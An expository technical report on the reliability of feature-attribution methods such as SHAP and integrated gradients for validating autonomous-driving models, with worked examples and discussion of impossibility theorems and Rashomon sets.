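# Reliability of Feature-Attribution Explanations for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving Models

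## Driving models, feature attributions and their use in validation

Engineers now develop much of the software that controls autonomous vehicles by machine learning, fitting a model to recorded driving instead of writing out its rules. Such a model can drive well even if its makers have little idea why it braked at a given moment. Feature-attribution techniques are meant to provide part of the explanation. They give each input feature (a pixel, a measured distance, another road user) a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. If the highest scores for a braking decision are on the pedestrian ahead, a safety engineer may take that as a sign that the model brakes for a sound reason, whereas high scores on a billboard may indicate a fault. Both inferences assume that the scores describe the model accurately, which requires separate evidence.

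### Where learned models sit in a driving system

Engineers usually divide the driving task into perception, prediction, planning and control. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024), a systematic review of 84 publications, uses much the same division. Perception uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to determine which objects are present, where they are, and what the signs and markings mean. Prediction estimates where the other road users will go. Planning picks a route, then a manoeuvre such as a lane change, then a path that the vehicle can physically follow without hitting anything. Control converts the path into steering and braking commands. In a modular system each of these is a separate component, so when the car fails to brake for a cyclist, engineers can check whether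 perception missed the cyclist or planning failed to account for a cyclist that perception had detected.

An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one learned network that maps sensor data to a planned path or to driving commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the appeal of this approach to problems at the interfaces between modules. Developers may tune a perception module to a detection metric that has little to do with good planning, and a prediction module may output futures that the planner cannot use. Training all the parts together for the final driving behaviour avoids these problems. However, it also makes errors harder to trace, which is one reason explanation methods attract interest here.

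Commercial systems have moved in the same direction. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar readings over time, and a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. Both feed a "World Decoder". Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) lists driving actions and predictions about other road users among the system's outputs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo trains the whole model end to end, as Tesla does. Yet Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. These positions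 differ less than they appear to, because engineers can train a system end to end and still have it output objects and predictions that they can check along the way.

A driving model rarely has one obvious output to explain. The target of attribution may be a detected object, another car's predicted path, a choice of manoeuvre or the final trajectory, and scores computed for one may not hold for the others.

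Much of the research on attribution in driving uses smaller models than these, and two kinds come up repeatedly. The first is gradient boosting. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an input ("is the car ahead closer than ten metres?") until it reaches a prediction. Gradient boosting adds such trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe one such model, built with the software library XGBoost, that predicts lane changes. A single small tree is easy to read, but a sum of hundreds is not. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) note in *Rashomon in the Streets* that tree models of practical size may need the same explanation techniques as neural networks.

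The other kind is the graph neural network (GNN), which takes as input a scene graph, where nodes represent the objects in a traffic scene and edges represent the relations between them. *ROADSCENE2VEC* (Malawade, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents an open-source tool that builds these graphs. The nodes are cars, motorcycles, bicycles, pedestrians, lanes, lights and signs. The edges record direction (such as front left or rear right), lane membership and distance in steps. Two objects within 4 feet of each other are labelled "near collision", and further labels follow at 7, 10, 16 and 25 feet. To build a graph from a camera image, the tool detects the objects, projects the image onto a view from above to estimate each object's position, and then works out the relations.

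A GNN starts with a list of numbers for each node. Each layer updates a node's numbers using those of the nodes it shares an edge with, so after two layers a car's numbers also depend on its neighbours' neighbours. A pooling step may then discard the nodes that seem least useful for the task, and a readout step merges the rest into one list for the whole scene, which the network uses to make its prediction. In the tool of Malawade and colleagues, another network takes a sequence of these lists, one per video frame, and estimates whether a collision is coming.

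Spieker and colleagues applied both kinds of model to the same task, using Qualitative Explainable Graphs (scene graphs that record distance and movement in broad categories) as the shared input. Their boosted trees take one pair of objects at a time, the vehicle and one other road user, and score how likely that road user is to have caused the vehicle's action. The trees are easier to inspect than the GNN, but they score each pair without information about the rest of the scene. The GNN takes in the whole graph, but identifying which object mattered requires an attribution method.

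### How attribution methods compute their scores

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for an input with $d$ features and $f(x)$ for the number that the model returns, for example its score for "brake". A feature attribution for this prediction is a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. An attribution method is a procedure that computes such a list, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, count dozens of them. Nearly all need a baseline $x'$, a reference input (or a set of them) against which to measure contributions. "The pedestrian's distance contributed 0.5" is an incomplete statement until one adds "compared with a scene without a nearby pedestrian", or whatever the reference was. Many methods also aim for completeness, which means that the scores add up to the whole difference that they set out to explain:

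$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness fixes the total and leaves open how to divide it. SHAP, a family of attribution methods, divides it with a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the joint winnings of a cooperative game. The features play the part of the players, and the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

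Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ runs over every subset of $N$ that leaves out feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are "present". In the simplest version, the features in $S$ keep their actual values and all others take their baseline values. The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when one adds the features in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of adding features.

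Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the scores for each game. This uniqueness is much of the reason the method is well regarded. However, it holds for a given $v$, and the theorem provides no guidance on how to choose $v$.

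A small case shows the rule at work. Suppose that a model outputs 1 ("brake") only if a pedestrian is both close and approaching, and 0 otherwise. In the scene at hand both conditions hold, so the output is 1. Take as baseline a scene in which neither holds, with output 0. There are two orders in which to add the features:

- Add "close" first, and the output stays at 0, since the pedestrian is not approaching. Then add "approaching", and it rises to 1. The whole change goes to "approaching".
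- Add "approaching" first, and nothing happens until "close" arrives. The whole change goes to "close".

The average over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5, and the scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. The scores do not show that closeness alone has no effect on the model's output, and a reader might take 0.5 to mean that it would move the model halfway to braking. A model that simply adds 0.5 for each condition would produce the same pair of scores, so the scores alone cannot distinguish a conjunction from a sum.

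Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, reaches its scores by another road. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

$\alpha$ marks the position on the line from the baseline $x'$ ($\alpha = 0$) to the input $x$ ($\alpha = 1$). The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ alone changes a little, and $x_i - x'_i$ is the total change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps.

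The braking rule has no derivative because its inputs are either 0 or 1. The product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, which Sarpong and Commey use as their running example, gives the same four outputs and fills in the values between them. At position $\alpha$ both features equal $\alpha$, so the derivative with respect to each is $\alpha$, and the integral of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is 0.5. For this baseline, integrated gradients therefore agrees with the Shapley values, but the agreement depends partly on the choice of the product. The function $x_1^2 x_2$ also matches the braking rule on all four scenes, yet integrated gradients then returns 2/3 and 1/3. The Shapley values stay at 0.5 each because they depend only on the outputs for those four scenes.

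Which attribution method is practical depends on the model type and the computation required. Computing Shapley values exactly means evaluating $v$ on all $2^d$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. For boosted trees, TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to compute exact values quickly. For other models, programs sample some of the orders or subsets, which introduces estimation error. Integrated gradients takes little compute for neural networks but needs a derivative, and trees have no useful one because their output jumps from one constant to another. Spieker and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients with the GNN to find the most relevant object, and SHAP to rank that object's features.

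Two other techniques, LIME and attention weights, are common in the driving literature. LIME generates altered copies of an input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple (usually linear) model that gives most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution scores. Attention weights are numbers inside some neural networks that set how much each part of the input counts when the network combines the parts internally. Researchers often display these weights as if they were attributions.

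The formulas above are defined for a handful of features and a single output number, so they need some adaptation for camera-based planners, which take in millions of pixels and return a path. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the images from six cameras into small patches of similar pixels and treat each patch as a feature. For the single number, they use the distance between the path the planner chooses on the full images and the path it chooses on altered ones. A set of patches scores highly if the planner produces nearly the same path when only those patches are visible and a substantially different path when they are removed. They use both tests because either can mislead on its own. For example, removing a patch may change the path merely because the altered image looks odd.

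### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

An attribution for a driving decision can be assessed for faithfulness, stability and plausibility. Faithfulness is whether it reflects what the model actually uses. Stability is how little it changes when developers retrain the model or when the input changes slightly, and these two senses are worth keeping separate. Plausibility is whether it matches what people consider relevant.

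People can judge by eye only whether an attribution is plausible. A heat map centred on a pedestrian looks right to anyone who can drive, whether or not the network used those pixels. Kuznietsov and colleagues list this as a weakness of attention-based explanations, which may look plausible but be incorrect. Malawade and colleagues, for instance, colour the nodes of a scene graph by attention score and assume that high-scoring nodes had more impact on the decision, but the colouring does not test that hypothesis. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention weights led to near-identical predictions, so the weights cannot in general be the only correct account of what a prediction depends on. Conversely, an attribution that highlights a patch of empty road looks wrong but may accurately reveal a fault in the model that a safety engineer needs to see.

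Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody has a correct attribution to compare with. Researchers have to test it indirectly, for example by deleting the features with high scores and checking whether the output changes.

Stability under small input changes has a standard mathematical form. An attribution method is stable in this sense if there is a finite constant $L$ such that, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

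$$\|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|,$$

where the double bars measure distance. A small step in the input then produces at most a proportionally small step in the scores. Raw gradients, according to Sarpong and Commey, fail this condition in practice. But more stability is not always better. A method that returned the same scores for every input would satisfy the inequality with $L = 0$ and be useless.

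### Four comparisons

Papers in this field use the word "disagreement" for several different findings. At least four comparisons lie behind it, and they support different conclusions.

Two attribution methods can rank features differently for the same model and input. For example, SHAP may rank a pedestrian's distance first while LIME ranks the pedestrian's speed first. Because the model is the same, the difference must come from the methods' baselines, their treatment of absent features, or sampling error, and it is not evidence that the model is unreliable.

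One can instead apply a single method to two equally good models. A Rashomon set consists of the models for a task whose performance is within a stated tolerance of the best one, and its members may reach the same predictions in different ways. In the braking example, suppose that every close pedestrian in the available recordings is also approaching. A model that brakes for any close pedestrian then makes no more errors on those recordings than the model that checks both conditions. With the same baseline as before, its Shapley values are 1 for "close" and 0 for "approaching", while the model that checks both has 0.5 for each. Both attributions are correct because the models differ. Only the first would brake for a nearby pedestrian standing still at the kerb. Spieker and colleagues study this kind of disagreement in real driving scenes.

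A third option is to keep the model and method fixed and compare two nearly identical inputs. With the default thresholds of Malawade and colleagues, a car that moves from 16.1 to 15.9 feet away changes its label from "visible" to "near", which changes the scene graph. If the attribution then changes sharply, the method may be erratic, or the model may rely heavily on that label, in which case a faithful attribution should change sharply too.

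Finally, researchers can compare an attribution with human labels. The DriveLM dataset labels the objects that matter to the driver's decision in a subset of the nuScenes recordings of real traffic. Spieker and colleagues chose DriveLM with nuScenes because they knew of no other resource with such labels. This comparison measures plausibility. A mismatch can mean that the model relies on the wrong object, that the attribution is unfaithful, or that the annotator left out something relevant, and the comparison alone does not show which. A match is almost as inconclusive, since an unfaithful method can highlight the right object for the wrong reasons.

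If an experiment varies two of these things at once, for instance by explaining the trees with SHAP and the GNN with integrated gradients, it is impossible to tell which one caused the resulting disagreement.

### Proposed uses in validation

Validation means showing that a system is fit for its intended use. Researchers have proposed using feature attributions for four tasks in validation or closely related to it.

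The most modest use of attributions in validation is finding reliance on irrelevant cues. A developer might notice across many scenes that the attributions for a sign detector keep highlighting the pole or the sky, and investigate. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that industrial developers often apply integrated gradients, LIME or Grad-CAM (a heat-map method for image networks) to a finished perception network. It also gives a second-hand report that Grad-CAM maps for driving detectors sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving policy never used, which would send a developer after a fault that doesn't exist. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a variant that uses facts about the scene instead of pixels. In it, Ponn and colleagues trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict an object detector's score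 from these facts, then computed Shapley values for the forest. The values describe the forest, so they describe the detector only as far as the forest imitates it well.

When a developer uses attributions to look for cues the model should not rely on, a wrong attribution mostly wastes time, because the developer can check each suspect cue by changing it and running the model again. Attributions that show no suspect cues are more dangerous if someone concludes from them that there are none.

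A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that regulators need some view into a system to audit and certify it. The established road-vehicle safety standards offer little specific guidance on learned models. Attributions might fill part of the gap by providing evidence for a claim in a safety case, such as "the planner slows at crossings because of the pedestrians there". In their review, Kuznietsov and colleagues broadly favour explanation methods but warn that attribution methods can be inconsistent, hard to interpret and incorrect, and that simplified stand-in models give no formal guarantee of safety.

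The third proposal is to have the vehicle compute attributions as it drives and react if they look abnormal. Hacker and colleagues built a monitor of this type for traffic-sign recognition. It covers parts of the image in turn, maps how much each part affects the result, and measures how much the map differs from a stored typical map for that class of sign. Another system, ThirdEye, bases its warnings on how spread out a network's attention is, so the doubts about attention also apply to it.

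Yang and colleagues extended the idea to end-to-end planners. From each attribution they computed how concentrated the scores were over all six cameras together, how tightly they clustered within each view, and how unequally they were spread across the cameras, on the theory that a planner that relies on very little evidence is fragile. They tested this on three published planners with the nuScenes validation scenes. Together, the three statistics predicted whether the planned path would run into an obstacle with an AUROC of about 0.77, meaning that in 77% of random pairs of one colliding and one safe plan, the colliding plan got the higher risk score (chance would give 50%). Their rank correlation with the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path was only about 0.3. The attributions do seem to add information beyond how crowded the street is, since the number and layout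 of visible objects alone gave an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.64.

The result is encouraging but limited. The researchers compared planned paths with recordings, and the planners never drove. The best single statistic also varied between planners. Overall concentration, for example, had a correlation of 0.29 with path error for one planner and 0.04 for another. When the researchers replaced their attribution method with RISE, which averages the outputs for many randomly masked images, the AUROC fell to 0.67. Each attribution also requires many runs of the planner on masked images, which is awkward for a warning that must arrive in a fraction of a second. Finally, a warning signal only has to correlate with trouble, so its success does not prove that the attributions correctly identify what the planner used.

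Attributions can also be used to investigate crashes, the last of the uses considered here. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, argue that a vehicle's driving system should be able to explain its actions to accident investigators, and Kuznietsov and colleagues expect such explanations to help settle liability. An investigator needs to know what one model did on one occasion, so she needs the logged sensor data and the exact software version. Test-set averages and a retrained successor of the model are of little help to her. She usually also has a causal question, such as whether the car would have stopped if the pedestrian had worn a lighter coat. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods do not answer such questions without further assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers seldom state. A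 more direct way to answer the question about the coat is to alter the recorded images and run the model again.

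## Mathematical limits on feature attribution

Explanations would still sometimes disagree even if engineers could compute every attribution exactly. One reason is that features overlap. A pedestrian who is close in one video frame is nearly always close in the next, so the recordings do not determine which frame a model should use, and training may pick one by chance. The other reason applies even to a single model. A list of scores is a short summary of a complicated function, and very different functions can have the same scores.

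### Good models that rely on different features

Rashomon sets are named after the "Rashomon effect", a term Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 and took from the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. According to Spieker and colleagues, Breiman already noted that the importance scores of the input features varied between equally good models.

They take their formal definition of the Rashomon set from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019). Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, $L$ a loss that measures how wrong a prediction is, $\tilde f$ a reference model (usually the best one found) and $\epsilon > 0$ a tolerance. Then

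$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \bigl\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(\tilde f(x), y)] + \epsilon \bigr\}.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the situations $x$ and correct answers $y$ that the model could encounter. Nobody can compute that for real traffic, so researchers use the average loss on held-out recordings instead. The definition limits only average loss, so two models in the set can still disagree about particular scenes. They can differ by any amount in situations that the recordings do not contain.

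Fisher, Rudin and Dominici also proposed *model class reliance*, which measures how far a feature's importance varies over the good models. Write $I_j(f)$ for the extent to which model $f$ relies on feature $j$, for example the growth in its error when one shuffles that feature's values among the recordings. The quantity of interest is the range

$$\Bigl[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} I_j(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} I_j(f)\Bigr].$$

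When a feature's importance is measured across all the good models in a class, a lowest value well above zero means that every one of them relies on the feature. If the values range widely, the feature's importance in one model is a poor guide to its importance in another.

Even in a very simple case, models that predict equally well can give a feature any attribution score from 0 to 1. The scene graphs of Spieker and colleagues cover five frames and record distance in classes such as "very close" and "far". Suppose that a pedestrian's distance class is the same in frames 4 and 5 in every recording. Model A brakes if the class in frame 4 is "very close", and model B brakes if the class in frame 5 is "very close". The two models make the same predictions on all the recordings and so have the same loss. Consider a scene where the pedestrian is very close in both frames, with a baseline scene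 where the pedestrian is far away in both. The Shapley values for frames 4 and 5 are 1 and 0 for model A, and 0 and 1 for model B. A model that gives weight $w$ between 0 and 1 to frame 4 and $1-w$ to frame 5 also makes the same predictions on the recordings, and its Shapley values are $w$ and $1-w$.

The difference between models A and B could matter on the road. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb between the two frames, the class is "very close" in frame 5 only. Model B brakes immediately, but model A needs another frame before it brakes. The attributions reveal this difference, which no accuracy test on the recordings could detect.

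Whether they reveal it depends on the value function, however. The scores above come from the value function used so far, which Sarpong and Commey call interventional. It fills in baseline values even if the resulting combination (very close in one frame, far away in the next) never occurs. The main alternative is the conditional value function,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

the average output over situations that match the scene on the features in $S$. In the two-frame example, knowing the class in either frame settles the class in the other. If the models brake in a share $p$ of the recordings, $v$ therefore starts at $p$ and rises to 1 as soon as either frame is present. Each frame gets a score of $(1-p)/2$, and this is true of model A, model B and every mixture of them. The disagreement has gone, but so has the information about which frame the model reads. Sarpong and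 Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent, which adjacent video frames never are. An engineer who wants to know how this particular model would treat a pedestrian who appears suddenly needs the interventional version, and has to accept that its scores may change when the model is retrained.

### No single ranking fits every retrained model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, generalise this kind of example into a theorem. They assign each feature $j$ a non-negative importance $\varphi_j(f)$ in model $f$, typically the average absolute SHAP value over a test set. They then look for one ranking of the features, written $j \succ k$ if $j$ comes before $k$, with these properties:

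- It is *faithful* to a model $f$ if $j \succ k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair, so that either $j \succ k$ or $k \succ j$. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of attribution scores.)

The theorem needs one condition, which the authors call the Rashomon property. For any two features in the same correlated group, there are models $f$ and $f'$ that order them in opposite ways:

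$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f').$$

Under this condition, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to every model. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j \succ k$. If the ranking is also stable, the same order applies to $f'$. But $f'$ gives $k$ the higher importance, so faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k \succ j$, which contradicts the ranking. Choosing $k \succ j$ instead would contradict $f$ in the same way. Models A and B from the two-frame example are such a pair, so ranking either frame first misdescribes one of them.

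Caraker and colleagues also explain why one should expect the condition to hold. Suppose exchanging features $j$ and $k$ leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, and the model class treats both features the same way. If a model relies more on $j$ than on $k$, swapping its two inputs gives another model with the same expected loss and the two importances reversed.

Real features are rarely interchangeable to that degree, and high correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on a dataset of breast tumour measurements. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected from random ordering. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, had a flip rate of only 2% because one measurement was clearly more important. In a dataset of consumer loans, they found no unstable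 pairs despite correlations of up to 0.86. A ranking becomes unreliable when two features are both strongly correlated and similar in importance. A pedestrian's distances in two adjacent frames may well meet both conditions, whereas a pedestrian's distance and clothing colour would probably keep their order.

The core theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from its definitions: if two models disagree about an order, one fixed order cannot match both. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they compare their result with Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting and call their own version "trivially impossible". Arrow's result is much deeper because the contradiction remains even when the final ranking can depend on all the voters' preferences.

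The theorem leaves a developer three options. The first is to give up stability and describe one model at a time. The second is to give up completeness and report near-equal features as tied, as the paper does by averaging SHAP values over many retrained models. The third is to keep one fixed, complete ranking, which will be wrong about half the time for interchangeable pairs of features. The first option is often enough in validation, since the claim "this software version relies more on frame 5 than on frame 4" concerns a single frozen model. The theorem does not count against that claim, but it does count against applying it to the next version without checking again.

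### How uneven the importance can become

For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues also estimate how lopsided the credit becomes between two correlated features. Suppose that both carry the same signal and have correlation $\rho$. The first tree splits on one of them, more or less by luck. Once the model knows that feature, the other has only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of its original variance left to contribute, so later trees have less reason to use it. The authors assume that over $T$ trees the splits divide in the same proportion:

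$$n_{\text{first}} = \frac{T}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad n_{\text{other}} = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}.$$

If importance is also proportional to the number of splits, then the ratio between the two importances is

$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This is about 2 at $\rho = 0.7$ and about 5.3 at $\rho = 0.9$, and it grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1.

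The paper's own measurements do not support such large values. They are split counts from XGBoost models of 100 trees, trained on artificial data with 2,000 examples and 10 features, using 30 random seeds per setting. The paper then proposes a corrected ratio, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of a feature's signal that one tree captures. For a tree with a single split and normally distributed data, the theoretical value of $\alpha$ is $2/\pi \approx 0.64$.

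| Ratio between first feature and the others | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Corrected formula, α = 2/π | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.45 | 2.06 | 2.35 |
| Measured, one split per tree | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
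| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The original formula greatly overestimates the ratio for strongly correlated features and underestimates it for deep trees on weakly correlated ones, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The correction works fairly well for single-split trees at high correlation. For trees of depth 3, the best-fitting $\alpha$ drops to 0.30, and Caraker and colleagues give no value for depth 10 because the formula fits badly. The correction also removes the most striking part of the claim, the divergence still described in the abstract. With $\alpha = 2/\pi$, the ratio levels off at about 2.75 as $\rho$ approaches 1. Caraker and colleagues recommend treating these figures as order-of-magnitude predictions.

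A ranking can be unreliable even when the ratio is small. At depth 3, the favoured feature gets only about 1.3 times as many splits as the others, but if chance decides which feature is favoured, the order is still random. The ratio describes only how misleading one model's scores look, so the flip rate is needed to describe how often retraining would reverse them.

The paper surveys 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark suite, to find out how common such reversals are. For each dataset, 20 XGBoost models were trained and every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 was examined. A dataset counted as unstable if at least one of these pairs appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

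Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. They put the chance of catching a borderline pair at 32% in one passage and about 60% in another. But the test can also flag stable pairs by mistake. By their power calculation, a pair whose true minority share is 5%, and so should pass, has a 7.5% chance of being flagged. If a dataset had 50 such pairs and they behaved independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 98%. This may account for part of the steep rise with the number of features. The survey makes it plausible that unstable rankings are widespread in tabular data, but 68% is not a reliable estimate, and the survey does not cover driving scenes.

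The source also calls for some caution, as it is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, which gives good grounds to accept that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The core theorem needs only the Rashomon property, but the results on boosted trees rest on further axioms about split counts, and Lean cannot test whether those axioms hold for real models. At least one appendix result, which the core theorem does not depend on, is wrong. The appendix gives $-1/(m-1)$ as the average rank correlation between a fixed ranking of $m$ interchangeable features and a random ranking. The correct average is 0. With two features, for example, the random ranking agrees with the fixed one half the time (correlation 1) and disagrees half the time (correlation −1).

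### From average importance to a single decision

Most of the paper concerns *global* importance, which is averaged over a test set, but a safety engineer often has to explain one braking decision. The impossibility proof also applies to a single scene. If $\varphi_j(f)$ is the size of feature $j$'s score in that scene alone, models A and B still rank the two frames in opposite orders, so no fixed ranking for that scene can be correct for both.

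Caraker and colleagues go further in a remark, arguing that rankings for individual inputs are on average at least as unstable as global ones. They correctly note that averaging over many inputs removes some of the variation between retrained models, so individual scores vary at least as much as averages do. But a ranking flips only if the variation exceeds the gap between two scores, and the argument assumes that averaging leaves this gap unchanged.

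A global feature ranking can be unstable even when every local explanation is stable. Suppose that every retrained model gives the camera's distance estimate an importance score of about 0.9 by day and 0.1 at night, that the radar's estimate gets the reverse, and that retraining shifts each score by about 0.01. The ranking never changes in any single scene. Averaged over equal numbers of day and night scenes, however, both features score about 0.5, so a tiny shift decides which ranks first. Global instability is therefore weak evidence about individual driving decisions. Assessing those requires comparing retrained models scene by scene, as Spieker and colleagues did in the experiments described in the next section.

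### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

The result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) does not depend on retraining. It concerns someone who has the attribution for one model and one input and wants to infer how the output would change if a feature moved a little from its current value. For example, they might want to know whether the car would brake harder if the pedestrian were two metres closer. Bilodeau and colleagues call this *counterfactual model behaviour*, and much of what people hope to learn from attributions is of this kind.

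They treat the inference as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the model belongs to a set $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ of models that brake harder as the pedestrian gets closer, and the alternative that it belongs to a set $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ of models that brake less hard. The user sees only the attribution $\Phi(f)$ and applies some rule $h$, which gives the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule has to work for every model in the two sets, so its quality depends on the worst cases:

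$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting it ("inf" can be read as "minimum"). A rule that ignores the attribution and rejects with a fixed probability $q$ has a specificity of $1-q$ and a sensitivity of $q$. These add up to 1, so a useful rule must have a sum above 1.

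Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can be shown to beat guessing if the attribution method is complete and linear. A method is complete, in the original sense, if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

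A model that is such a sum, $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, is enough to show what goes wrong. By linearity, the score of feature $j$ depends on $f_j$ alone. By completeness, it must then equal

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)],$$

where $X_j$ comes from the baseline. The formula contains the value of $f_j$ at the current input and its average over the baseline, but not its slope near the current input, which is what the user wants to know.

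Suppose a pedestrian is 10 metres away and the baseline is a pedestrian at 50 metres. The first model's braking strength is slightly above 0.5 at 8 metres and 0.5 at 10 metres, then falls steadily to 0 at 50 metres. The second model's braking strength is 0.4 at 8 metres, 0.5 at 10 metres and 0.6 at 12 metres, then falls steadily to 0 at 50 metres. Distance gets a score of 0.5 in both models, so the score doesn't show whether the car will brake harder if the pedestrian gets closer. It would be dangerous for an engineer to assume that it will, because the second model brakes less as the distance shrinks from 12 metres to 8.

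If two models like these have the same attribution $a$, any rule must treat them identically. The rule's specificity is then at most $1-h(a)$ and its sensitivity at most $h(a)$, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

Conversely, two models that behave identically near the pedestrian can give different scores. Changing the first model only beyond 30 metres, so that its braking strength at 50 metres is 0.3 instead of 0, lowers the score to 0.2. If a model has the same braking strength at 10 and 50 metres, distance gets a score of 0, however sharply the model reacts to a small change around 10 metres. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial analysis that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

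The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with part of the baseline lying outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the model class is flexible enough to combine the same local behaviour with many different shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) are flexible enough, so the result is relevant to camera-based perception and planning networks. It does not directly cover scene graphs with a handful of distance classes, although the authors expect the same proof to work for discrete features with more than a few values. The braking rule from the first section shows that the ambiguity can arise even with yes/no features, since a conjunction and a sum received identical scores.

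This is a worst-case result. Real training may seldom produce a model that brakes less as a pedestrian approaches, and an engineer who could rule out such models on other grounds could infer more from the score. However, Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear methods can also fail on average, both in a mathematical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tabular data and images. In validation, a developer whose inference from SHAP scores depends on the model being well behaved between the baseline and the scene needs separate evidence that it is.

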